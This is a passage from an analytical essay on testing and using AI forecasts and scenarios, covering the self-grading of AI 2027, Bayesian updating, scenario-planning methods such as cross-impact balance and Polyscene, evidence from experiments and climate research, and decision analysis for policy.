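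The squared penalty rewards honest forecasts. Someone who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for forecasting 70 per cent. Claiming certainty raises the expected penalty to 0.30. The score is less useful for rare disasters. If a disaster doesn't happen, someone who gave it 1 per cent and someone who gave it 5 per cent receive penalties of 0.0001 and 0.0025, a difference that is negligible in any average.

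### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

*AI 2027* gave few probabilities that could be graded with a Brier score, so its makers invented a different measure. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace of the story. A pace of 1 means something is moving as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast.

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October. The rise took six months instead of two, so the actual pace was roughly a third of the predicted one. A benchmark prediction can be scored by comparing the actual gain with the predicted gain. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 per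 cent by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points, or 19 per cent of the predicted 13.

Other quantities did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the story's $18 billion, and most measures of computing power were on pace. Overall, the team put progress at about 65 per cent of the story's pace.

That number depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, which the team considers a less direct sign of progress than capability, so it averaged by category and got between 58 and 66 per cent. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75 per cent and the median is 84. To its credit, the team chose the less flattering method and explained why. But nobody had fixed the weights in April 2025, and the choice of method changes the result by as much as 26 points.

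METR's time horizon raises a similar problem. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's model, and at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty line on the *AI 2027* website. The line on the website is the one readers saw, so anyone writing a scoring rule in advance would probably have used it and recorded a miss.

The speed-up that AI gives to AI research had the lowest score, at 17 per cent. In a discussion at the newsletter Second Thoughts, the graders said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. They had written the story before METR published its trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By their revised estimate, AI had only reached the level they assumed for the start of the year by the end of it. Readers can also misread averages. In the same discussion, someone had quoted 80 per cent as the score for revenue,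 but it was the average for revenue, which was ahead of the story, and valuation, which was behind.

The team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. Some of these verdicts are easy to accept. Early agents for tasks such as booking travel did struggle to find users, and the team marked down its claim that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, since the real lead seemed to be two months at most. Other verdicts are more generous. In the story, coding agents take instructions through the chat programs Slack and Teams. The team found no especially large amount of this, but judged "the spirit of the prediction" correct. The team also predicted that models would be "frequently updated", and one reader, who had taken this to mean daily or weekly retraining, gave the prediction a B or B minus.

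Authors who grade their own scenario know what they meant, which both helps and tempts them to fill gaps in the text. This doesn't suggest bad faith, and the AI Futures Project published its misses along with a spreadsheet of the numerical items. A stronger test would have several people with no stake in the scenario grade it separately, then publish how often they agreed. Even they could not grade every claim. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can check whether a model was "aligned" until something goes wrong.

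The team then used the 65 per cent figure to push back the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* places the progress from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the team arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. The calculation assumes that a pace measured on revenue, benchmarks and chips also applies to a period when AI does the research, and nothing observed in 2025 tests that assumption.

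### The record of What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on his 2021 scenario. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo got it all right, then gives exceptions. The scenario predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. The scenario also predicted that an AI would first beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in late 2022. The expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen.

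Nobody wrote a resolution rule for the Diplomacy prediction, which is a hit if the deadline was "by the end of 2025" but a miss if it had to happen "during 2025". The events in both dated misses happened earlier than Kokotajlo expected, while most of the quantities in *AI 2027* are running late, so his record doesn't show a consistent bias towards predicting things too early. However, Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and chose which items to mention. The hits are also hard to judge without knowing what other well-informed people expected in 2021. If most of them would have predicted larger training runs, Kokotajlo deserves little credit for that hit.

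### Why early hits can prove little

How much a hit should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the event was if the story was wrong. Suppose a reader gives a story a 10 per cent chance of being broadly right. The story gave an 80 per cent chance to something that has now happened, and its rival gave it 60 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.08 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.13, or 13 per cent.

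If the event had been only 10 per cent likely under the rival, the same hit would have raised the story's probability to 47 per cent. In the original example, a miss would have lowered the story's probability from 10 per cent to about 5, a larger change than the hit produced. Five independent hits like the original would raise it from 10 per cent to 32. But hits, like assumptions, often share a cause. One very good new model, for example, can improve several benchmarks at once.

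The ServiceNow fall can be scored the same way, with illustrative probabilities. Someone who accepted the memo's mechanism in February might still have given only a 25 per cent chance to such a large fall in that quarter. Someone who expected trouble for software companies but no slump might have given it 15 per cent. For a reader who started at 10 per cent, the fall raises the memo's probability to about 16 per cent. Suppose the first person also gave a 60 per cent chance to job openings falling below 5.5 million, and the second gave it 2 per cent. Openings did not fall that far, which lowers the memo's probability to 7 per cent, below the starting 10 per cent. These results would barely change the probability of a version of the memo with every date two years later, so its defenders should say now which dates they would accept.

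Several of the memo's hits are even weaker evidence for its scenario. It describes strong growth and rising profits before the slump, and the American economy did grow at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent between July and September, helped by investment in AI. But people who expect AI to make everyone richer also predicted a boom.

Correct early predictions about capabilities are similarly weak evidence for a scenario's later social claims. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept every benchmark score in *AI 2027* and still expect AI to spread slowly. If they and Kokotajlo both gave a score an 80 per cent chance of being reached, reaching it shouldn't move a reader towards either of them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that surveyed forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But others may expect human-level AI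 later because they think benchmarks mean less, not because they expect slower progress on them. Epoch AI names this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI start-up, and benchmark scores can't settle it.

### Choosing questions by how much they would change a forecast

*Conditional Trees*, a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, describes a procedure for finding better questions. Researchers asked experts which events in the next few years would most change their view of a distant outcome, and then what would matter next if such an event occurred. They used the answers to build a tree of questions.

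A question is worth asking if its answer could move the forecast a long way and either answer is reasonably likely. The Brier score gives one way to measure this. Suppose a reader puts the chance of unemployment above 10 per cent by June 2028 at 5 per cent, and is considering two questions about 2027:

- **Do companies that lose sales respond by automating faster?** The reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a yes, which would raise the forecast to 12 per cent. A no would lower it to 2.
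- **Does the best AI pass some new benchmark?** A yes and a no are equally likely. They would move the forecast to 6 and 4 per cent.

The expected improvement in the Brier score is the average squared change in the forecast. For the question about companies it is 0.3 × 0.07² + 0.7 × 0.03² = 0.0021, and for the question about the benchmark it is 0.01² = 0.0001. The question about companies is therefore 21 times as informative, although the benchmark would probably get more news coverage.

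For the AI study, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answers would help them predict whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

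Eight judges is a small sample, and they reported how they expected to change their minds, which may differ from what they do once the answer is known. No one will be able to score the outcome for decades, either. Still, the result suggests that the questions people enjoy forecasting are often poor ones for settling an argument. Anyone testing a scenario could ask both its author and a critic which event before the end of next year would change their mind most.

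### Using a panel for the rival's probabilities

A reader who lacks a rival's probabilities can use some from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, regularly surveying more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. It also asks superforecasters and members of the public many of the same questions. Many LEAP questions are about adoption and impact, which scenario authors tend to neglect.

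In its first results, published in 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. If each of those hours still produced 25 per cent more output, as earlier surveys implied, labour productivity would be about 4.5 per cent higher than without AI. That is a large effect for one technology, but far smaller than the changes in *AI 2027* or the Citrini memo. Readers can also track the share of assisted hours each year, but surveys disagree about what counts as assistance, so the question has to name one survey.

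The panel's forecasts for 2030 can't be scored yet, but forecasters' earlier mistakes are a reason not to treat any panel as a neutral referee. In a 2022 tournament held by the institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6 per cent chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

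Forecasters have also been too optimistic. Respondents to a separate survey on AI in 2025 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, and it reached 81. But they predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Correcting all their forecasts in the same direction would therefore have made one of these errors worse.

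## What scenario planning practice offers and how well it works

Some planners stopped trying to predict the most likely future and turned to sets of scenarios, partly because forecasts had a poor record. Governments and companies have used such sets for more than half a century, but for most of that time hardly anyone tested whether they help.

### From RAND to Shell

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, wrote scenarios to make officials think through how a war might begin and what they would have to decide during it. He and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points (cited in Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, *Polyscene*, 2026). A scenario can do this even if nobody believes the events will happen.

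Ted Newland brought scenario planning to the oil company Shell, according to McKiernan's *Prospective thinking* (2016), and Pierre Wack and other planners there refined it. Shell's scenarios of the early 1970s ranged from oil producers restricting supply to continued growth with no crisis. When the oil embargo came in October 1973, Shell's managers had already worked through something like it. The method then spread quickly. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies said they used it by 1981.

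One company's success with one shock is weak evidence that scenario planning works, and we would probably not hear about a company whose scenarios had left out the embargo. A later study found that firms using scenarios grew faster and made more profit, but as Phadnis and colleagues point out, strong firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning. The term also covers more than one method. Wack ended one of his two well-known 1985 articles with a cryptic diagram that scholars have been trying to interpret ever since, according to *Methods for Building Scenarios*.

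### The usual procedure

Suppose an employment ministry has to decide how many retraining places to fund for office workers. Planners start with the decision and its deadline, because these determine what is relevant. If the ministry signs five-year contracts with colleges in 2026, it needs to think about 2031 and can ignore 2050.

The planners then list the driving forces, meaning anything that could change how well the decision turns out. Some are nearly settled, such as the number of people who will turn 50 by 2031, while others are very uncertain, such as the price of AI agents or the next government's employment law. The critical uncertainties are the forces that matter most to the decision and are hard to predict. Workshops often choose two of them and combine two possible outcomes of each to get four themes. The ministry might choose how quickly firms reorganise around AI, and whether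 people who lose their jobs can find similar work without retraining. If firms reorganise quickly and similar work is scarce, the courses will be full. If similar work is plentiful, many of the places could stay empty however fast AI spreads.

Each theme becomes a story that starts from the present. Abdelwahed and colleagues list the usual standards for a story: it should be plausible, consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge what the organisation already expects. The stories should also differ in structure, rather than being high, middle and low versions of the same story.

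Finally, the planners test their options in every scenario. *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop* (Franco, Meadows and Armstrong, 2013) compares this to putting a design in a wind tunnel. Phadnis and colleagues ran this step with American transport agencies that were choosing among investments in roads, railways and ports. Each participant divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in one scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. An investment counted as robust if people found it useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none.

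This procedure's weak point is the choice of two uncertainties. If workshop participants use one for AI progress, they have only one left for everything that firms, voters and governments might do about it.

### Morphological analysis

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s to handle more factors than that. An analyst lists the factors and the values each can take, checks which pairs of values are impossible, and removes every combination that contains one of those pairs. There are far fewer pairs than combinations, so people can debate each pair.

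The British Government Office for Science used a version of it for *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). When the office built its original set in 2023, it had five critical uncertainties with two extremes each, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Eliminating the incoherent ones left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, so the other eight were dropped by judgment rather than for incoherence.

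The Centre for Future Generations used nine yes-or-no conditions, which give 512 combinations. Ruling out one pair of values removes a quarter of them, or 128 futures, so each rule needs careful checking. Under one rule, without an international agreement, no developer can be a year ahead of everyone else while America's lead over China is under a year. Read literally, this excludes a future in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of all its rivals, because a lead of under a year includes having no lead.

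The Centre also left out scenarios in which powerful open models lead to no large-scale misuse. It says it did so because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers, not because the harmless case is unlikely. This is a defensible way to choose what to prepare for, but it means readers can't infer anything about the danger of open models from how often they do damage in these scenarios.

### Cross-impact balance

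Two factors can be in states that are possible together but hard to sustain. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance method, published in 2006, tests for this by scoring how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. A story passes if, for every factor, no alternative state has a higher total score than the one in the story.

This small example uses invented scores. AI progress is fast or slow, adoption is wide or narrow, and government rules on AI use are strict or light. Each column shows the push towards a factor's first state, and the push towards its other state is the same number with the opposite sign.

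| Source of the influence | Towards fast progress | Towards wide adoption | Towards strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +1 | +2 |
| Slow progress | – | −1 | −2 |
| Wide adoption | 0 | – | +1 |
| Narrow adoption | 0 | – | −1 |
| Strict rules | 0 | −2 | – |
| Light rules | 0 | +2 | – |

In one familiar story, AI improves fast, everyone adopts it and governments stand aside. Wide adoption fits this story, because fast progress and light rules together give it a score of 1 + 2 = 3. But the story fails because fast progress and wide adoption would push governments to act. Together they give strict rules a score of 2 + 1 = 3, so light rules score −3.

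Only two of the eight possible stories pass. In one, progress is fast, rules are strict and adoption is narrow. Adoption is narrow there because wide adoption scores 1 − 2 = −1, and rules are strict because strict rules score 2 − 1 = 1. In the other, progress is slow, rules are light and adoption is wide. Most people would first write a different story, in which fast progress comes with wide adoption or slow progress with narrow adoption.

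That result is too fragile to make much of. It depends on the zeros, which mean that investors pay for AI development whatever happens. If customers' money matters too, so that wide adoption pushes towards fast progress by one point, the slow story also fails. If narrow adoption also holds progress back by one point, no story passes and the imagined world never settles. The matrix lets a critic see which number to dispute, change it and run the test again.

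A rejected story may also turn out to be true for a few years. For example, governments could take until 2029 to respond to a boom that began in 2026, and many workers could lose their jobs in between. Abdelwahed and colleagues raise the related objection that both methods return an end state but not the sequence of events leading to it.

### Polyscene

Polyscene, which Abdelwahed and colleagues built, produces sequences of events. It uses automated planning, a branch of computer science that finds a series of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The analyst describes the actors and what they want, the events that can happen, and the conditions each event needs. Polyscene then looks for every outcome that a permitted sequence can reach within a set limit, such as five events, rather than for a way to reach a particular goal. Two sequences count as different scenarios only if they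 lead to different outcomes for the drivers the analyst cares about.

A simplified version of Shell's problem shows how the rules work. In one sequence, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the oil cartel imposes an embargo. In another, the cartel splits and growth continues. The embargo needs a united cartel for as long as it lasts, so the program checks this rule throughout the sequence and discards any story that breaks it. If the program checked only when the embargo began, it would miss a story in which the cartel split a month later with the embargo still in force.

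Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on six countries, starting from news records up to 1 January 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, each either at war or not, so there are 32,768 possible outcomes. The program reached eight of them within five events. Five pairs were at war in at least one of those eight outcomes, and they included all three pairs that went to war by January 2026.

Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would include three given pairs only about 2 per cent of the time. But random choice is too easy a standard, because anyone who followed the news in 2021 could have named some of the hostile pairs. The program's rules were also published after the wars, so hindsight could have influenced the choice of rules or countries, even unintentionally. In a second trial, on shipping, the program found the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the diversion of ships from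 the Red Sea from December 2023, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. A list of scenarios for 2031, published now, would be a much better test.

The program does not favor familiar futures over strange ones, which is hard to avoid in a workshop, and an analyst can rerun it when conditions change. But someone still has to specify what the actors can do. For AI, that means writing rules for how employers, regulators and voters respond, which is the least understood part of the problem.

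### Three sets of AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science updated its set of AI scenarios in June 2026. The set now has six critical uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation. The office groups the five scenarios by how fast AI improves. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates in Take-Off.

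The office left out any response by the British government so that departments can add a policy and see what changes. This makes sense for testing policies but produces odd futures. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces large numbers of office workers by 2030 and the government does nothing. Someone who reads that as a forecast will expect more damage than a government facing an election would be likely to tolerate.

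In the OECD's narrower working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four trajectories, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score each on nine abilities, from language to handling physical objects, and add two variants of each, such as one in which AI forgets what it learns. They also give reasons for and against a trajectory's plausibility, which few scenario authors do.

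The OECD paper's estimate for a stall is already too low. It assumes that AI would level off at about twice its measured task length, so that in mid-2030 it could complete four-hour software tasks half the time. The Government Office for Science cites a METR measurement of 12 hours from February 2026, the month the OECD paper was published. AI could still stall at a higher level, but a ministry using this trajectory should raise the figure first. The British set has no early stall. Even in its two slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, so a department that uses only that set never tests its plans against AI that stops improving next year.

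The Centre for Future Generations has five scenarios with ten endings, several of which share the same opening years. Its Plateau, for example, leads either to A Bright Winter, in which investment in ever larger models fails to pay off, or to Decentralised Mayhem, in which cyberattacks do serious damage. The pair is useful because people's safety differs between the two endings even though AI progresses at much the same speed.

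| Set | What separates the futures | Where adoption and jobs come in |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Pace of AI progress, then five other uncertainties | Separate scores, but adoption generally rises with capability |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Pace of AI progress | Mostly left to the reader |
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine conditions, mainly about AI systems, developers and governments | Treated as results of other conditions |

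All three sets therefore lean towards the single story's mistake of letting capability determine what society does. The Centre considered job losses and rapid uptake as conditions but dropped both as "downstream", reasoning that the number of users depends heavily on what AI can do and job losses largely on how autonomous it is. But the steps between a capability and its social effects can take decades or hardly any time. If a set of scenarios assumes one speed, a ministry can't use it to see what happens if that speed is wrong.

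The Government Office for Science separated job displacement from adoption after reviewers commented on its first set of scenarios. It acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would be more widely used. It also accepts that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, especially if laws or organisations hinder its use, but none of its five scenarios describes that future. A department that wants to know whether its productivity forecasts depend on rapid adoption would have to write a sixth scenario.

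The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) pairs each level of AI progress with both a well-prepared and a poorly prepared workforce. Using only these two uncertainties leaves out a great deal, including war and regulation. But readers can see how much preparation matters if AI progress turns out the same, which they cannot do with the OECD's four trajectories.

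### What experiments have found

Scenario planners often claim that considering several futures makes people less overconfident. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, found some support for this. MBA students gave ranges for quantities they knew something about, such as a company's market share, and widened them after working with scenarios. The study had no control group, so some students may have widened their ranges because they had to think about the question again.

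Extreme stories can narrow people's forecasts instead of widening them. A note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* reports that when people had to give reasons for extreme outcomes, their ranges sometimes shrank because they did not believe their own reasons. An official who finds an AI takeover story silly might likewise become more certain that little will change.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group. Their psychology students forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades, and those who read one or more scenarios became more confident than those who read none. These students knew less about their subjects than Schoemaker's students knew about theirs, which may partly explain why the results differed from his.

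In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported a different problem in scenario exercises with experts. Specialists worked through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, which then seemed at risk of losing Quebec. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. Support theory predicts this, since spelling out the ways an outcome could happen makes it seem more likely. The exercises affected open-minded experts most, although they were the better forecasters in the rest of his research.

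Suppose that after a scenario exercise, an expert puts the chance of Canada's survival at 70 per cent and of its break-up at 50. These add up to 120 per cent, so at least one is too high. Dividing both by 1.2 makes them coherent, at 58 and 42 per cent. But if the expert began at 80 and 20, the exercise has more than doubled the estimated chance of a break-up without supplying any new evidence about Quebec. Workshop organisers can catch this by asking participants for probabilities before and after the exercise and having them check that each set adds up to 100 per cent.

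The findings on decisions are more encouraging. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, reported in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated that quality themselves. In the business game described in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players who imagined different futures were more willing to change a strategy that had stopped working, though this depended on how well they had been doing.

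The three field studies by Phadnis and colleagues come closest to government work. Invited experts judged 16 possible investments for the next 30 years at a state transport department and 15 at an ocean port. They answered the same questions before the workshop, after working with one scenario, and after hearing about all the scenarios.

At the port, experts changed 71 per cent of their judgements after working with a single scenario, and the changes tended to match how the investments had fared in it. When the group working with that scenario had found an investment useful, 63 per cent of the changes were favourable, compared with 47 per cent across all investments. When the group had found the investment wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. The researchers had assigned the scenarios by stratified random sampling, so an expert's view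 of a real port project depended partly on which scenario they happened to get. Experts who had been completely certain changed only 37 per cent of their judgements.

The port experts' average confidence barely changed after they had heard about all the scenarios, going from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent, even though 69 per cent of individual judgements had changed. This fits neither Schoemaker's result nor Kuhn and Sniezek's.

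In the third study, held at a federal agency, 27 experts recommended how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65 per cent of recommendations before the workshop to 50 per cent afterwards, while one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 per cent. This is the most encouraging result for governments, because plans that are easy to change are worth more when nobody knows what AI will do.

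This evidence is weaker than it looks because the significance test treated the 351 recommendations as independent, though they came from only 27 people. The least flexible option lost 53 recommendations, about as many as it would lose if four people changed all 13 of their answers. The questionnaire also identified the flexible options, and there was no control group. Flexibility usually involves trade-offs, and the study did not test whether the new choices were better.

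Even good scenarios can go unused. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) describes a city water utility whose planners wrote diverse scenarios for supply and demand. Most of the operational managers didn't know what to do with them, and when someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few were interested.

### The warning from climate research

Climate researchers have relied on scenarios longer and more heavily than anyone in AI. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 emissions scenarios built on four families of storylines, without assigning them probabilities. In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in the journal *Climatic Change* that storylines like these make people overconfident. They wrote that each added detail makes a story seem more likely and makes it harder to think of other routes to the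 same emissions. Past energy projections had already proved too narrow, and they expected detailed scenarios to make this worse. Their argument drew on general research into judgement, much of it the same research that raises doubts about AI stories. It gives good reason to worry, but Morgan and Keith didn't measure how much the climate storylines misled anyone.

A later scenario, RCP8.5, went wrong more visibly. It is a pathway to very high greenhouse gas concentrations by 2100, and it was the only one of four standard pathways with no climate policy. Many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that it had been meant as an unlikely, high-risk future. The pathway required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, but coal use had already levelled off. Hausfather and Peters estimated warming of around 3°C by the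 end of the century under current policies, compared with almost 5°C under RCP8.5.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied the same year that RCP8.5 matched total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 to within 1 per cent, and that it remained useful for planning up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended heavily on estimates of emissions from land use, and that emissions from fossil fuels were falling below the pathway. Other defenders said that warming could release more carbon from soils and permafrost, so concentrations might be high even if human emissions were not.

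Fifteen years of agreement with RCP8.5 is weak evidence for what happens in 2100, because the standard pathways hardly differ in their early decades. The feedback argument is stronger, but it supports using RCP8.5 as a stress test, which Hausfather and Peters did not oppose. They objected to labeling it "business as usual". In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

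This could happen without anyone lying. The scenario came without a probability and was the obvious one to pick for "no new policy", so readers took it as a forecast of what would happen without new policy. The British AI set could be misread in the same way, since all five of its futures leave out British policy and any of them could be presented in a briefing as what will happen if ministers do nothing.

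### Whether to attach probabilities

Climate researchers had been arguing about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios ever since the IPCC published its storylines. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist, wrote in 2001 that if experts did not say how likely the scenarios were, users who knew less would guess. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on what people choose to do. They saw no scientific way to assign probabilities to such choices, although one might do so for an uncertain physical quantity.

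Most AI scenario developers side with Grübler and Nakicenovic against assigning probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues assign none because the uncertainty is too great. The Centre for Future Generations considered including likelihoods but decided against it, so that policymakers would attend to each future and the choices leading to it. This is reasonable, because a minister may stop reading about a disaster if it is labelled 5 per cent likely.

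But planners can't avoid judging likelihood altogether, since calling a future plausible is already a rough judgment of how likely it is. *Scenario planning*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that some guides advise choosing scenarios of roughly equal probability, which requires planners to estimate the probabilities first. For example, probabilities of 25, 35 and 40 per cent would be acceptable, but 1, 10 and 89 per cent would not.

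Part of the disagreement goes away if panels assign probabilities to broad outcomes instead of detailed stories. For Take-Off, a panel could reasonably estimate the chance that AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work by 2030. The OECD's four trajectories come close to covering every possible pace of progress, so a panel could give them probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. The five British scenarios overlap by design, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 per cent. A panel would do better to estimate the chance of each of the three rates of progress behind them, and then the chance of wide adoption at each rate.

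Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection still applies to the government's own future decisions. A ministry shouldn't put a probability on its own policy and then treat that as a fact about the world. It can instead ask for two estimates of the chance of mass job losses, one if it does nothing and one if it funds the retraining places.

Often a rough probability is enough to decide whether to prepare for a scenario. Suppose preparing costs £50 million and would save £1 billion if something like the scenario happened. Leaving aside risk aversion, the preparation is worth paying for if the chance is above 5 per cent. Experts who can't agree on a figure may still all agree that it is above 5 per cent. If they don't, the ministry knows which disagreement to look into.

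## Using a scenario in a policy decision

Officials can act on a scenario without believing it will happen. They need to know what acting would cost, how much harm it would prevent, and whether a less expensive measure would be enough for now.

### When acting pays

Suppose a health ministry has read about the ransomware wave in *Europe 2031* and is deciding whether to replace outdated hospital software for £300 million. A wave of attacks would cause £2 billion of damage with the old software and £500 million with the new. All figures are illustrative, and the table gives total costs in £ million.

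| | Attacks happen | No attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the software | 300 + 500 = 800 | 300 |
| Do nothing | 2,000 | 0 |

If the chance of attacks is p, replacing the software costs 300 + 500p on average and doing nothing costs 2,000p. The two are equal when 1,500p = 300, so replacing the software is cheaper on average if p is above 20 per cent. At 25 per cent the ministry should replace it, even though the attacks probably won't happen.

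Here p is the chance of any wave that the software would help against, not the chance of the full story of *Europe 2031*.

A vivid account of a hospital in chaos gives an official no reason to change the numbers in the table. If it moves the official's estimate of p from 10 to 25 per cent, the ministry will spend £300 million because the writing was vivid. If the story also mentions that most of the hospitals rely on one supplier, the official has learned a relevant fact and should raise the estimate of the damage.

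A cheap first step can change the answer. Suppose the ministry spends £30 million now on plans, contracts and trained staff, so that it can replace the software quickly if it gets a warning, such as a series of attacks abroad. A warning comes in time before 60 per cent of waves, and there is a false alarm in 10 per cent of the futures without one. The average cost is then

- with attacks: 30 + 0.6 × 800 + 0.4 × 2,000 = 1,310
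- without attacks: 30 + 0.1 × 300 = 60.

Doing nothing is now cheapest if p is below 8 per cent, taking the first step is cheapest from 8 to 32 per cent, and replacing everything at once is cheapest above that. An official who puts p at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 30 per cent should therefore both choose the first step.

This arithmetic stops being useful when someone enters an enormous harm, because almost any probability then justifies almost any expense. It can also justify opposite policies, since a small chance of an AI takeover is an argument for slowing down and a small chance that a hostile country builds superintelligence first is an argument for speeding up. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend every extra precaution by pointing to a catastrophe, while the harm from excessive precaution is harder to see because nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented.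 For extreme harms, policymakers need to estimate how much each policy would change the probability, which a forecast that gives an event a 20 per cent chance does not show.

### Robust decision making

The 20 per cent threshold assumes that the new software prevents three quarters of the damage and that the ministry installs it in time. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at RAND in 2003, tests a policy when people can't agree on such numbers. Analysts use a computer model to run the policy through hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for the conditions that the failures have in common, change the policy to handle them, and run it again. Officials consider probabilities late in the process, when they ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be before they should choose a different policy.

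Lempert and David Groves tried this with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's long-term plan did badly mainly when the climate became drier, supplies from elsewhere shrank and less rain reached the groundwater. The agency could watch for those conditions without first settling how likely they were.

The hospital programme illustrates the method on a small scale. Suppose attacks would do £0.5, 1, 2 or 4 billion of damage, and that new software in every hospital would prevent 25, 50 or 75 per cent of it. The attacks could come when the programme is a quarter, half, three quarters or fully finished. That makes 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 futures. The programme fails if it prevents less than £300 million of damage, which happens in 22 of them. Early attacks are the biggest problem, since the programme fails in nine of the 12 futures where it is only a quarter finished.

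The ministry could therefore start with the hospitals that have most to lose. Suppose the first 25% of the work provides 50% of the protection, the first 50% provides 75%, and the first 75% provides 90%. The programme now fails in 16 futures, at no extra cost. In 15 of those, the damage is only £500 million or the software prevents only a quarter of it. The ministry can't do much about the size of an attack, but before it signs the contract it can find out how attackers usually get into hospitals.

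A policy that fails in 16 of 48 futures doesn't necessarily have a one in three chance of failing, because the count depends on the ranges someone chose, as Chen did for the model of the Citrini memo. The method also can't find failures with causes that the model leaves out, such as doctors refusing to use the new software.

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They recommend that governments fund technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international talks regardless of when they expect transformative AI, because these would be useful whether it arrived in 2030, in 2050 or by a quite different technical route. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if it arrives soon, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs only if it arrives later. They want officials to say openly when a policy depends on a particular arrival date.

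### Reassessment triggers

If a policy starts with a cheap first step, somebody has to notice when to take the next one. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessment, which are signposts that also start a review. They would revise any plan that assumes a long timeline if AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI had substantially automated more than half of AI research.

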